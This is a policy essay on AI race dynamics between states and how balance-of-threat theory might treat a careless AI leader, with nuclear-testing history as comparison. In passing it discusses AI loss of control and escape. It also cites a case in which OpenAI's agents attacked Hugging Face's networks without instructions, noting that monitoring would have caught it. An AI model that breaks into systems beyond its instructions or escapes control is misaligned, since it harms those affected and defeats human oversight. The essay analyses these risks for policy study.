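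A state that has fallen behind has a harder choice, because its best technology is technology it barely understands. It waits if enmity is moderate or the technology is poor, which makes the world safer than if the two states were evenly matched. But if enmity is high and the technology is decent, it risks deploying it. The leader may then deploy something riskier than it would like, to end the contest before the other state causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace, in which runners who are neck and neck can win honestly and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may only be able to win by cutting a corner.

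Better safety research can also backfire. In one of their examples, where enmity is fairly low, both states can hold back their most powerful AI systems as long as those systems carry a disaster risk above about 20 percent. Once research brings the risk below about 17 percent, both states deploy them at every stage of the race. Each deployment is safer, but the states deploy more often.

China is only some months behind, which makes it a capable laggard in these terms. Whether the American lead makes the world safer would then depend mostly on how bad each government thinks losing would be. A leader has some influence over that, since a government that talks of dominating the others gives them good reason to fear losing.

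### The most optimistic government

None of this requires greed or fear. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of actors who all want what is best for everyone, where any one of them could launch a project that affects them all. Each judges independently, and with some error, whether the project would do more good than harm. If it is harmful, most will probably see that, but it goes ahead if even one does not, so the decision in effect belongs to the most optimistic actor.

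If each actor independently has a probability *p* of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one of *N* actors will launch it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 10 percent, that chance rises from 10 percent with one country to 41 percent with five and 88 percent with twenty. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the planet still cools because the twentieth goes ahead.

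The release of wild rabbits in Australia is a convincing real case of harm done without intent. Many people could have released them before 1859, when Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting. He reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If all twenty governments relied on the same scientists, their errors would not be independent. They would tend to be wrong together, and the chance that at least one is wrong would fall back towards 10 percent. That chance also depends on the number of actors. A survey that Rendall and colleagues cite counted 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries in 2020, but few of those countries are near the frontier today. The curse probably applies mainly inside the leading state, where several companies could each take a dangerous step.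 Unless the government sets a common limit, the least worried company determines how fast the country moves.

Optimists about AI risk may also be more likely to become leaders. Bostrom and colleagues note that some actors lack the ability to launch a project only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and stopped working on it. A government that thought superintelligence very dangerous would be less likely to encourage the investment that puts a country in the lead.

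Actors can correct for the unilateralist's curse without communicating if each asks how likely it is to be right when everyone else has considered the question and decided against acting. In the version that Bostrom and colleagues work out, a single actor should go ahead with anything that looks beneficial, while one of four should go ahead only if the benefit appears to exceed the typical size of its own errors. The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes this point against people who treat the curse as a flaw in collective action that affects every kind of actor.

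That is fair, but it is not much comfort when the optimist is a government whose voters and companies want it to go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues raise a more serious doubt, which is that people who defied the majority have often turned out to be right. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, but publishing secret documents does not risk killing everyone.

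### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

People who argue for racing usually treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* before disputing them. If neither country races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

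They also state the best supporting arguments fairly. Safe AI would bring enormous benefits, and the sooner the better. Researchers may need highly capable systems to learn how to control them, in which case slowing AI down would also slow safety research. If AI begins to improve itself, a small lead could quickly become decisive.

Critics of racing to build advanced AI mainly object that its advocates misjudge the payoffs. Racing makes several catastrophes more likely, including loss of control of the AI and a preventive war by a country that fears falling behind. Winning may also be worth less than advocates expect, because it is doubtful that the first country to build such systems could dominate the others.

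Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premise that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other country, including nuclear powers, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt, but argue that it is a reason not to race. A rival that understood this would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it if it escaped control. The system could provide such an advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when control would be hardest. Even a controlled superintelligence would give whoever commanded it enough power to end democracy at home.

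They conclude that the game is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does too. This swaps the payoffs of 3 and 4 in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, so a country does best by racing only if it expects the other to race.

The argument is strong against anyone who wants to race for total dominance. But Katzke and Futerman deliberately take no position on how likely loss of control is. They show that it would be terrible for the winner, which the leader in the worked example already knew. That leader put its own loss at ten times the value of the prize and still raced, because it thought hurrying added only four percentage points to the risk. A government that thinks loss of control is unlikely may likewise weigh the chance of its own destruction and decide to race anyway.

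*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each either pause, with no danger, or race, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. With that risk in the worked example, the expected loss would be 150, more than the whole prize, and the leader would stop even if it gave no thought to foreigners. In the paper's model, both states pause if both think a catastrophe would be bad enough, and both race if they fear it less than the other's victory. Between these cases, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so.

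Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control. China may not be racing yet, but they warn that American talk of a race may persuade it to start. The United States has continued a dangerous project after its rival was gone before. It built the atomic bomb partly out of fear that Germany would build one first, but it carried out the first test in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered in May. In 1942 Edward Teller had realised that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but Stafford and colleagues note that some worry lasted until the test.

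### A careful leader and a careless rival

The best reply to these arguments is that a careful leader who slows down may hand the lead to somebody less careful. Roussel and colleagues found a range of cases, which they call "Subversion", in which this happens. The leading state fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, so it pauses, and the state behind races because it sees its one chance to overtake. The danger remains, and the state that worries less about it is now the more likely one to build superintelligence.

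*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, in which the players race however bad the shared catastrophe would be if the winner's advantage is large enough. A country convinced that its rival will take the risk anyway cannot avoid the catastrophe by holding back, so the size of the catastrophe no longer affects its decision.

The worked example put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent if the leader went slowly, even though the rival would then win half the time, so it treated the rival as equally careful. Suppose instead that the leader's own risk is 1 percent if it goes slowly and 5 percent if it hurries, while a winning rival would run a higher risk. Hurrying then makes the world safer only if the rival's risk is above about 9.4 percent, nearly twice the leader's risk when it hurries, so a rival that is only as reckless as a hurrying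 leader is not a good enough reason to hurry.

The reply therefore depends on facts about the rival, and a leader has a motive to misjudge them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. They think such certainty is implausible, partly because a country's own restraint can influence its opponent.

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that would each stop developing a dangerous technology if the other did, but each suspects that the other may be the type that never stops. When trust is low, they never stop, which makes eventual disaster certain. When trust is high, they are very unlikely to race for ever. At intermediate levels, they may stop at once or race for ever. Better monitoring helps in the end, but at first it can do harm, because a firm that will quickly learn whether its rival has stopped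 is tempted to wait and see.

A different defence of racing accepts that safety takes time and argues that a lead provides it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States give up some of its advantage to work on safety at the critical moment. His argument agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' result for the leader, but it assumes that the leader would use its lead this way when the time came. It could instead decide to get further ahead.

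### What American leaders have said and done

American officials' public statements about AI are mostly about winning. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces them through President Trump's first months back in office. An executive order in January 2025 treated existing AI safeguards as obstacles to American technological leadership. The following month, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". In May the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Supporters of the ban warned that China would win without it.

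In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. The plan included research on understanding and controlling AI systems, but earlier that year the administration's cost-cutting drive had targeted all federal employees still on probation, a group that included most of the government's AI specialists. In September 2026, after company chiefs had called for a slowdown, Trump played down the idea and insisted that the United States was ahead of China "and all others".

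In these statements, Trump and Vance said a lot about what Americans would gain or lose and very little about the risk to countries outside the race. We would expect this from a leader acting on the calculation in the worked example, but a sincere optimist would sound much the same.

Washington's actions fit the careful-leader defence badly. A government that was racing only to keep superintelligence away from a careless rival would guard its advantages. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, even allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that American policy is not consistently aimed at racing. A government following Aschenbrenner's advice would also be preparing to give up some speed for safety, and they see little concern in the administration about whether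 superintelligence would have safe goals.

Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, and concludes that deregulating for a lead that lasts only months makes no sense. But such a small lead would also give a careful American government less room to slow down on its own.

The heads of AI companies have been more open about this dilemma than politicians have. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In September, Amodei called for slowing development of the most capable models, and within a day the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him.

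In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin (2026) says that none of the rival AI companies wanted to be the first to show restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety concerns would delay his company's sale. AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint.

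Martin adds that capital spending on AI could reach 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027, so a slowdown would probably affect the whole economy. A president who imposed one would immediately answer to American voters for the losses. If the worked example is roughly right, ten-elevenths of the slowdown's benefit would go to people who cannot vote in American elections.

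## Whether the theory can count carelessness as a threat

Walt's balance-of-threat theory ought to help predict whether foreign governments will react to what American laboratories do, but there is a simple argument that it gets the answer wrong. In the theory, states balance against the threats they perceive, and they judge a threat by a state's overall power, its proximity, its offensive power and how aggressive its intentions seem. A leading state that is merely careless has no aggressive intentions, so the theory predicts little balancing against it, however many people its mistakes might kill.

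The last step follows only if Walt thought a state needed hostile intent to be a threat, because a leader without aggressive intentions still has its power and its weapons.

### Whether a threat needs hostile intent

In *Testing theories of alliance formation*, Walt called threats "a function of" the four factors, which leaves open how they combine. Suppose a friendly superpower scores 9 out of 10 for power, 2 for proximity, 8 for offensive power and 0 for aggressive intentions. Adding the scores gives 19 out of 40, a fairly serious threat, but multiplying them gives 0, which means no threat at all.

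Walt's later remarks fit better with adding the factors together. In a 2024 interview with Fletcher Security Review, *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism*, he started with power and treated each of the other factors as a reason to worry more. He said a powerful state nearby that also wants to overturn the existing order is "even more threatening".

Walt (2002) was more explicit in *American Primacy*. He wrote that the most powerful country always looks at least somewhat threatening because others "cannot be entirely sure it will use its power wisely and well". He argued that benevolent behaviour weakens their desire to restrain it but never completely removes it. As one sign of this, he cited a recent vote that had cost the United States its seat on a United Nations human rights body.

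Walt did not think hostile intent was necessary for a state to be a threat, although he thought it could make an enormous difference. He noted that the response to Nazi Germany was sluggish until events "dispelled any confusion about Hitler's ultimate aims". But Nazi Germany did have hostile aims, so the case cannot show how others would treat a powerful state without them.

The claim that states respond to perceived threats is sound, but it makes carelessness easy to miss. Foreign officials can learn a lot about American intentions from speeches, treaties and troop movements, and still know almost nothing about how securely an American company tests its models.

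The argument is partly right. If two leading states are equally powerful, distant, well armed and friendly, the four factors don't distinguish them, even if one takes great care with its AI systems and the other takes hardly any. The theory can count the careless state as a threat because of its strength, but not as a greater threat because of its carelessness.

### Threats and hazards

Under some official definitions, carelessness would create a hazard rather than a threat. The US Department of Homeland Security's DHS Risk Lexicon (2010) distinguishes a threat, which has a target, from a hazard, which has none. Negligence, error or an unintended failure can create an accidental hazard, such as a chemical storage tank in a loading area without a concrete barrier. An adversary intends harm, and becomes a threat by also having the means to do it.

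Under these definitions, a careless leader is a hazard, not a threat. But *Definitions*, a list that the US disaster agency FEMA took from the same lexicon, has a broader entry under which a threat can be a natural occurrence with the potential to do harm. Under that entry, a hurricane would be a threat, and so would a badly run laboratory.

The more useful difference is that people who mean harm react to defences. The department calls the danger from them an adaptive risk. Terrorists who see a new fence may choose another target, but the storage tank does not react to a barrier built round it.

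AI could begin as a hazard and become a threat. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Converging Risks* (2026), warns that weak oversight of a powerful AI system is a vulnerability, but that a system nobody can control may itself become a threat. The laboratory is a hazard until the system escapes and begins to react to defences and pursue goals that its home government does not share. An alliance against that government would not help by then, because the government would probably be a victim too.

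### Indifference as a kind of intention

The change to the theory that stays closest to Walt's writing is to treat disregard for other people's safety as a kind of intention. Walt's *In the National Interest* (2005) advises that the strongest country should never seem too eager to use force or "indifferent to the human consequences of its actions". The 2002 article urged American leaders to keep convincing others of their "good will, good judgment, and sense of restraint".

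Several of Walt's complaints are about judgment rather than good will. He thought the United States had genuine grounds for its 1998 cruise missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan, but that acting on inconclusive information made it look overeager. He also thought President Bush's phrase "axis of evil" led key allies to question American judgment. On Iraq, he criticised leaders who want a war and can distort the intelligence process to get the answers they want. An official who listens only to reassuring experts on AI has a similar failing.

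These examples all involve military force, so applying them to AI laboratories goes further than Walt did. The extension is reasonable because he worried about side effects as well as attacks. He wrote that once Washington had embraced preventive war, no country could be confident that an American decision to fight would leave its interests unharmed.

If indifference counts as intention, governments will react much more strongly to a leader that knew about a danger to them and went ahead than to one that never noticed the danger or honestly thought it small. The leader could reassure them by giving them a say. Walt recommended this for military force, proposing a "buddy system" in which Washington would normally hold back unless at least one other major power joined in.

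Weak states with unsafe reactors pose little problem for this version of the theory. Armenia's Metsamor nuclear plant stands about 16 kilometres from Turkey in an earthquake zone, but Armenia keeps it running largely because it has few other ways to generate electricity. Armenia seems to be acting more from need than indifference, and it is also a weak state.

Large polluters are harder for this version of the theory to explain. President Trump has twice taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement, which seems fairly indifferent to the fate of countries like the Maldives, yet no military coalition has formed in response. A defender could answer that emissions do their damage slowly and that every country produces some, so indifference about them is less alarming than indifference about a technology that might kill everyone at once.

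A bigger difficulty is that Walt expected coalitions against known aggressors because such states are hard to appease. An indifferent government is much easier to appease, because it gains nothing from its neighbours' suffering and will often take precautions if somebody makes them worthwhile. The Americans got compensation for the Trail smelter's damage without forming an alliance. Indifference may therefore alarm other governments without giving them the same reason to ally.

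### Accidents as offensive power

The theory could also count the ability to cause a disaster by accident as offensive power. Walt's category already includes an ideology that might bring down foreign governments, and an ideology can spread without anybody sending it. Malicious software can too. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the NotPetya malware of 2017 spread automatically and disrupted organisations far beyond its original target. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, which had aimed it at Ukraine and presumably did not set out to cripple Maersk, a Danish shipping company. An AI system that can break into foreign networks when instructed might also do so without instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

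This version predicts that the state with the most capable AI will worry others most, however well it behaves, because it could cause the worst accident. This version therefore cannot distinguish a careful leading state from a careless one, which is the problem it needed to solve.

If the ability to cause accidental damage counts as offensive power, the theory makes a poor prediction about nuclear power. France has more than fifty reactors in the middle of Western Europe, so it ought to be one of the most threatening countries on the continent. Luxembourg has complained for years about the French plant at Cattenom, near its border, but has remained France's ally. If gradual damage counts too, the largest polluters become major offensive powers. Limiting the category to sudden disasters would exclude the polluters, but it would still include France, as well as Armenia because of one old plant.

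A leading state that believed this version of the theory would have little reason to be careful, since other countries would fear its abilities either way and would be reassured only if it fell behind.

A state can use the risk of an accident to coerce others. Thomas Schelling, an American strategist, wrote about the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government deliberately lets a crisis become harder to control so that its opponent will give way. A leading state could similarly refuse to make its AI development safer until others made concessions. That would be coercion, however, which counts as hostile conduct in the original theory.

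### Care and control as a fifth factor

A more direct approach would be to add a fifth factor to Walt's four, covering how carefully a state conducts dangerous activities and how much control it has over them. The Federation of American Scientists uses a similar combination, "Capability, Intent, and Control", in discussing AI as a source of threat.

A state can be concerned about the harm AI might do without having much control over its development, and the reverse is also possible. A president might worry a great deal about safety but leave AI development to companies that no agency supervises closely. A military programme might control its systems tightly but have little concern for foreigners.

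With this factor, the theory predicts that a careless leader provokes more resistance than a careful one that is equally powerful and friendly. It also predicts that resistance will ease if the careless leader reforms, even if that leader stays just as powerful. The original theory predicts neither.

If the new factor is added to the others, Armenia becomes a serious threat to Turkey because of its Metsamor nuclear plant. If the factor counts only in proportion to the damage a state could do, Armenia mostly stops counting as a threat, while a leader in AI still counts. So do large polluters, which are both powerful and careless. Excluding most of them requires limiting the factor to dangers that could destroy a state or come close to it. Rising seas may eventually do that to the Maldives, but a country of about half a million people cannot balance against the United States and China.

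Whether the theory should include care depends on an older dispute about accidents. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to fail because their parts interact in unexpected ways and trouble spreads before the operators can work out what is happening. Small faults can combine into a disaster without negligence or malice. If advanced AI is like this, a leading state is dangerous in proportion to what it builds, and adding carelessness as a fifth factor contributes almost nothing if the theory already counts accidents as offensive power.

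Researchers who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants concluded that some organisations run hazardous operations with very few accidents because they learn from small failures and let the people closest to a problem stop work. If AI laboratories could do the same, some leading states could be more careful than others, and other governments could ask a leading state for specific safety practices.

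The Federation doubts that AI companies can easily keep up such habits amid rapid innovation and commercial competition, and it warns that people become complacent as AI systems grow more reliable. But the Hugging Face case suggests that ordinary care can still make a difference, because OpenAI thinks the kind of monitors it already used elsewhere would have given warning in time. The case is therefore weaker evidence for Perrow than a flaw that nobody could have found would be.

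### Threat as expected harm

American security agencies often describe risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. A more radical repair would replace the theory's four factors with a similar formula. A state would then be as threatening as the harm others can expect from it, which is the probability of a disaster times its size times their exposure to it. Hostility would still matter, but only because it makes some disasters more likely.

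Exposure also matters more than distance for this kind of threat. Walt expects nearby states to be more worried, but an AI system that escaped in California could reach Australia as quickly as Mexico. Estonia, which runs most of its public services online, might have more to fear than a nearer country that still relies on paper.

Pollution is the hardest case for this version of the theory. Emissions are certain to do harm, the total is enormous, and low-lying Bangladesh is badly exposed. If this version were right, Bangladesh would be looking for allies against the two largest emitters, China and the United States. Instead, it campaigns alongside other vulnerable countries for money and emission cuts. Walt himself treats climate change as a problem of cooperation. In the Fletcher Security Review interview, he called it a compelling reason for states to work together, but listed as obstacles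 that they may disagree about how serious it is, what to do about it and who should pay.

The formula works better for a weak state with an unsafe reactor. A serious accident is unlikely in any given year and the fallout would mostly affect the region, so the formula predicts that the nearest neighbours will worry and that others will mostly ignore the risk.

This version also counts dangers that nobody could prevent. In 2010 ash from an Icelandic volcano grounded flights across Europe, and further eruptions are certain. The version therefore makes Iceland a standing threat to European airlines, though nobody blames Iceland for the eruptions. It needs to count only harm that the state could avoid by behaving differently, which makes the state's care relevant again.

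Multiplying the average probability of an accident by its average severity can also give the wrong answer. Suppose that a leader is equally likely to go slowly or to hurry. If it goes slowly, there is a 1 percent chance of an accident with a severity of 100. If it hurries, there is a 5 percent chance of one with a severity of 1,000, because the system that escapes will be more capable. The expected harm is 1 if it goes slowly and 50 if it hurries, so the average is 25.5. Multiplying the average probability, 3 percent, by the average severity, 550, gives only 16.5. This is too low because hurrying raises both the probability and the severity. The Federation likewise treats the standard formula as a rough guide rather than a literal equation.

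Even when calculated correctly, expected harm is probably a better guide to what governments should worry about than to what they do worry about. People tend to fear an enemy more than an equally harmful accident, and Walt was trying to explain how governments actually choose their allies.

### Why an alliance cannot prevent an accident

These repairs all change how threatening a careless leading state appears, but they do not explain what an alliance could do about it. Alliances usually work by changing an opponent's mind. Walt said that Finland and Sweden joined NATO because Russia seemed more dangerous and "more willing to take risks", and membership makes a Russian attack on them riskier for Moscow. DHS likewise defines a deterrent as working by causing an adversary fear, doubt or anxiety, which a hazard such as a leaking valve cannot feel.

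If deterrence fails, an alliance can also fight. In 1991 more than thirty countries drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. By Walt's rough figure, their combined economic output was a hundred times Iraq's. That strength would not have made a faulty Iraqi chemical plant safer, and it would not help against a software error in California. A country that balanced by building its own advanced AI might make things worse, because its laboratories could have accidents too.

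This is a strong objection to treating an accident as if it were an attack. But governments and companies choose what precautions to take against accidents, and other countries can influence that choice. In the worked example of a leader racing for superintelligence, the leader's payoff from hurrying was only 5 higher than its payoff from slowing down. If other countries reduced the payoff from hurrying by slightly more than 5, perhaps by restricting trade, the leader would do better to slow down.

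The penalty has to be for the carelessness, not for the accident. Hurrying raised the chance of catastrophe by only four percentage points, so a penalty imposed only after a catastrophe would have to be more than 125 to have the same effect. After a worldwide catastrophe there might be nobody left to impose it, and the threat would do little to deter a leading state that the catastrophe would destroy anyway. Nuclear deterrence can rely on retaliation after an attack, but deterring carelessness requires other governments to know about it before an accident happens. That is difficult when even Hugging Face could not tell for days whose agents had attacked it.

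Pressure works best on a leader that knows the risk and is nearly undecided about whether to hurry. If the leader believed that hurrying added only half a percentage point to the risk, it would expect to gain 40 from hurrying instead of 5, and the penalty needed to deter it would be eight times as large. Giving the leader better evidence of the risk would be easier than imposing that penalty.

The reply supports the claim that carelessness can provoke a response, but not that the response will be a military alliance. Withholding trade, demanding tests and organising votes against the leader are forms of soft balancing, which a strict reader of *The Origins of Alliances* could fairly call a different subject.

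### Three leading states

The versions are easiest to compare using three imaginary leading states with the same power, location and AI systems. The first is hostile but careful, the second is friendly but careless, and the third is a careless rival.

To calculate expected harm, suppose a third country faces a 2 percent chance of a deliberate attack by a hostile leader, which would do it 200 units of harm. An AI catastrophe would do it 1,000 units of harm, and has a 2 percent chance under a careless leader and 0.1 percent under a careful one. The rival is both hostile and careless, so the expected harm from it includes both dangers.

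| How threatening the leader looks | Hostile and careful | Friendly and careless | Careless rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original theory | High | Low to moderate, from its power alone | High |
| Indifference counts as intention | High | Moderate if it knows the risk, lower if not | High |
| Accidents count as offensive power | High | Moderate, and no lower if it reforms | High |
| Care and control added | High | Moderate to high, and lower if it reforms | Highest |
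| Expected harm | 5 | 20 | 24 |

The original theory fits the hostile and careful leader. Its actions are deliberate, so an alliance can deter it, and of the repairs, only expected harm makes much difference. Under expected harm, with these figures, the friendly leader is four times as threatening as the hostile one, so a government that followed the formula would have to consider siding with its enemy against its friend. It is hard to imagine any foreign ministry doing that. The formula should also be used cautiously to predict behaviour, because the ranking depends entirely on numbers that nobody can measure well.

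The original theory and its repaired versions differ most on a leading state that is friendly but careless. Its allies have more ways to influence it than its enemies do, because its officials will talk to them, but the allies also have more to lose by annoying it. Even the version with a fifth factor should therefore predict that allies will complain privately and ask for safety tests long before they form anything like a coalition.

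The careless rival is the hardest to deal with. The original theory already predicts that states will balance against the rival's hostility, so an observer can't tell from the existence of a coalition whether carelessness mattered. The coalition may also increase the danger if it makes either side more afraid of losing, as Stafford and colleagues' model suggests. Measures that help against deliberate aggression could therefore make an accident more likely.

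Comparing how different governments view the United States would be useful, because they see the same laboratories and the same safety record but disagree about American intentions. China regards the United States as a rival, and Chinese officials may also fear its carelessness. Japan and Germany have usually been friendly with it.

In *The Predatory Hegemon* (2026), Walt argues that earlier American governments directed their malevolence at acknowledged adversaries, not partners, but that this has changed under Trump. If European governments now think Washington is willing to harm them on purpose, Walt's original theory can explain their wariness without reference to AI safety.

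### Which observations would tell the versions apart

These repairs could leave balance-of-threat theory able to explain any outcome. Walt had no rule for combining his four factors, and a fifth gives a scholar one more thing to adjust after seeing the result. If a coalition forms, the scholar can say the leader looked indifferent, and if none forms, that it looked merely mistaken. In 1997 the political scientist John Vasquez similarly complained that realists, including Walt, kept amending their theory of balancing to save it from awkward evidence. The charge is strongest when someone rates a state's care after seeing how its neighbours reacted, so anyone using a fifth factor should rate care beforehand, from inspections or incident records, and should say how bad a danger must be before it counts. The same rule should then apply to polluters and reactors, even where it gives an embarrassing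 answer.

With the ratings fixed in advance, the most informative event would be a serious safety failure in a friendly leading state whose foreign policy had not changed. The original theory predicts that its allies will behave much as before. If they begin to restrict its AI products or vote against it in international bodies, carelessness is probably having an effect. They might also do so to protect their own AI companies, so it would help to look at allies that have none.

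Evidence could also come from a leader that became more careful. Suppose it admitted foreign inspectors and slowed its riskiest tests but kept the most capable systems in the world. Resistance should fall if other governments were responding to its carelessness, and should continue if they were responding to its ability to cause accidents. Under the original theory, resistance should change little if their trust in the leader's intentions stayed the same, although the inspections might themselves increase that trust.

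Comparing how foreign governments respond to two accidents of similar size would help to test whether indifference matters in itself. In one, officials had read a warning and ignored it, and in the other, no competent test would have found the flaw. If foreign governments punish the leading state only for the first, they may resent its indifference, or they may simply expect a state that ignores warnings to have more accidents. The best comparison would therefore be one in which the leading state had since replaced the officials responsible. Continued punishment would then point to resentment more than to a new estimate of the risk.

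A government's requests may be the easiest evidence to collect on whether it mainly fears American domination or an American accident. A government that fears domination will want comparable AI systems of its own and may accept some danger to get them quickly. One that fears an accident will ask for test results, warnings and a delay, and it should be nearly as worried by a careless laboratory in a friendly third country.

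## How states have responded to dangers nobody intended

Governments have dealt with careless powerful states before, mostly over nuclear technology. Several learned that another country's bomb test, reactor or satellite had exposed their people to radiation, or might. They had to decide what to demand and whether to reconsider their alliances. Their choices are the closest thing to a test of whether states balance against carelessness.

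### Japan and the Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it administered as a United Nations trust territory. The test, called Castle Bravo, had a yield of 15 megatons, a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Its planners had expected 6 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Radioactive dust fell on inhabited atolls more than 100 miles away, and the Americans took two days to evacuate the people of Rongelap and Utirik. The dust also fell on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Its 23 crew members came home ill, and one died that September. The National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from American tests might account for 55 percent of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae.

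The test's scientific leaders had some warning of how large the explosion could be. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history published by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, found that the bomb's designers had sent them an upper limit of 15 megatons on 18 February for use in safety planning. Kunkle and Ristvet think even a 6-megaton explosion would have contaminated the islands. The worse mistake was about where the dust would go. After a similar test in 1952, scientists could account for only about 5 percent of the debris, and some assumed that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere. The forecasters for Bravo therefore expected dangerous dust from a column 15 miles wide, but it came from a cloud about 100 miles wide.

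The planners took some care to protect the islanders. They widened the safety margins in their forecasts and fired four of the six bombs in the series from barges, partly to reduce fallout. But they had decided to avoid evacuating the nearby atolls, partly to save money, when nobody knew where most of the 1952 debris had gone. That decision was at least negligent and came close to recklessness. Kunkle and Ristvet's account may favor the planners slightly, since Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, but it relies heavily on declassified records.

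The *Lucky Dragon* had been 14 miles outside the official danger area. The Americans had drawn that area to keep foreigners from learning about the bombs, and it had little to do with radiation. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had shifted unexpectedly. The officers who ran the test told the Commission soon afterwards that the forecast had been nearly right.

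Japan was an ally that depended on American protection and had suffered two atomic bombings nine years earlier. Some 30 million Japanese signed petitions against hydrogen bombs, but their government took a different approach. In April 1954 the foreign minister, Katsuo Okazaki, said in a speech that the tests were necessary for the security of the free nations, including Japan, and that Japan's fishing industry should receive compensation, according to an American embassy report to the State Department. In May, Japan estimated its losses at $7.07 million and blamed the Americans for failing to set an adequate danger area, according to another telegram to the State Department. In October it asked them to move the tests as far away as possible, or at least make them smaller. The Americans first suggested paying $150,000, and in January 1955 they paid $2 million.

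Japan also sent a research ship to measure contamination in the Pacific. Leonard (2011), in *The 1954 Shunkotsu Maru Expedition and American Atomic Secrecy*, found that the government mainly wanted the expedition to reassure the public and reduce the political damage from supporting the tests. It even invited American scientists to join.

The alliance did suffer. Allison (1954), the American ambassador in Tokyo, reported in May that neutralists and pacifists had gained strength, though they were "by no means dominant". Doubts about rearmament had grown, and recruitment to the new Japanese armed forces was reportedly down, though he thought the fall might be a coincidence. His telegram is contemptuous of the Japanese reaction, so it is a poor guide to Japanese motives, but he had good reason to watch for a drift towards neutrality. The State Department's *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary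 of State to the President* (1954) recommended paying compensation promptly, sharing scientific information and consulting Japan regularly as a full partner.

Japan restored diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union in 1956, but in 1960 it signed a revised security treaty with the United States. In notes attached to that treaty, the United States agreed to consult Japan before making major changes to its forces' equipment there, which most people took to cover nuclear weapons. Japan responded to American carelessness by seeking money, precautions and a say in American decisions from inside the alliance.

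### From fallout protests to a partial test ban

The Marshall Islanders suffered most from the American nuclear tests and had the least power to respond. In April 1954 their representatives petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests or, failing that, to require precautions and compensation. American officials called these suggestions "eminently reasonable" but kept testing in the islands until 1958. According to the National Security Archive, people exposed to Bravo's fallout received no compensation until the mid-1960s. The islanders could not have sought allies, because the United States governed them.

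India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" on all nuclear tests. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea within weeks. They believed the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons and that Moscow would catch up by breaking the agreement or withdrawing from it.

Even close American allies were uneasy. The N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Tests of H-Bombs*, a London dispatch of March 1954, relayed a newspaper report that Britain, Australia and New Zealand objected to larger Pacific tests without prior consultation. But in September all three joined the United States in a new alliance, the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, so they were evidently more worried about communist expansion than about American bombs.

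The protests grew as scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and in children's teeth. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and announced that it would explode a 50-megaton bomb. It did so despite an appeal from the UN General Assembly. The bomb produced far less fallout than Bravo because its fireball never touched the ground.

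In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout was one of several reasons. President Kennedy also hoped to reduce tension after the Cuban missile crisis and make it harder for more countries to acquire the bomb. Much of the pressure for the treaty came from the nuclear powers' own citizens, whose children were also drinking milk contaminated by fallout. No coalition forced the three governments to sign.

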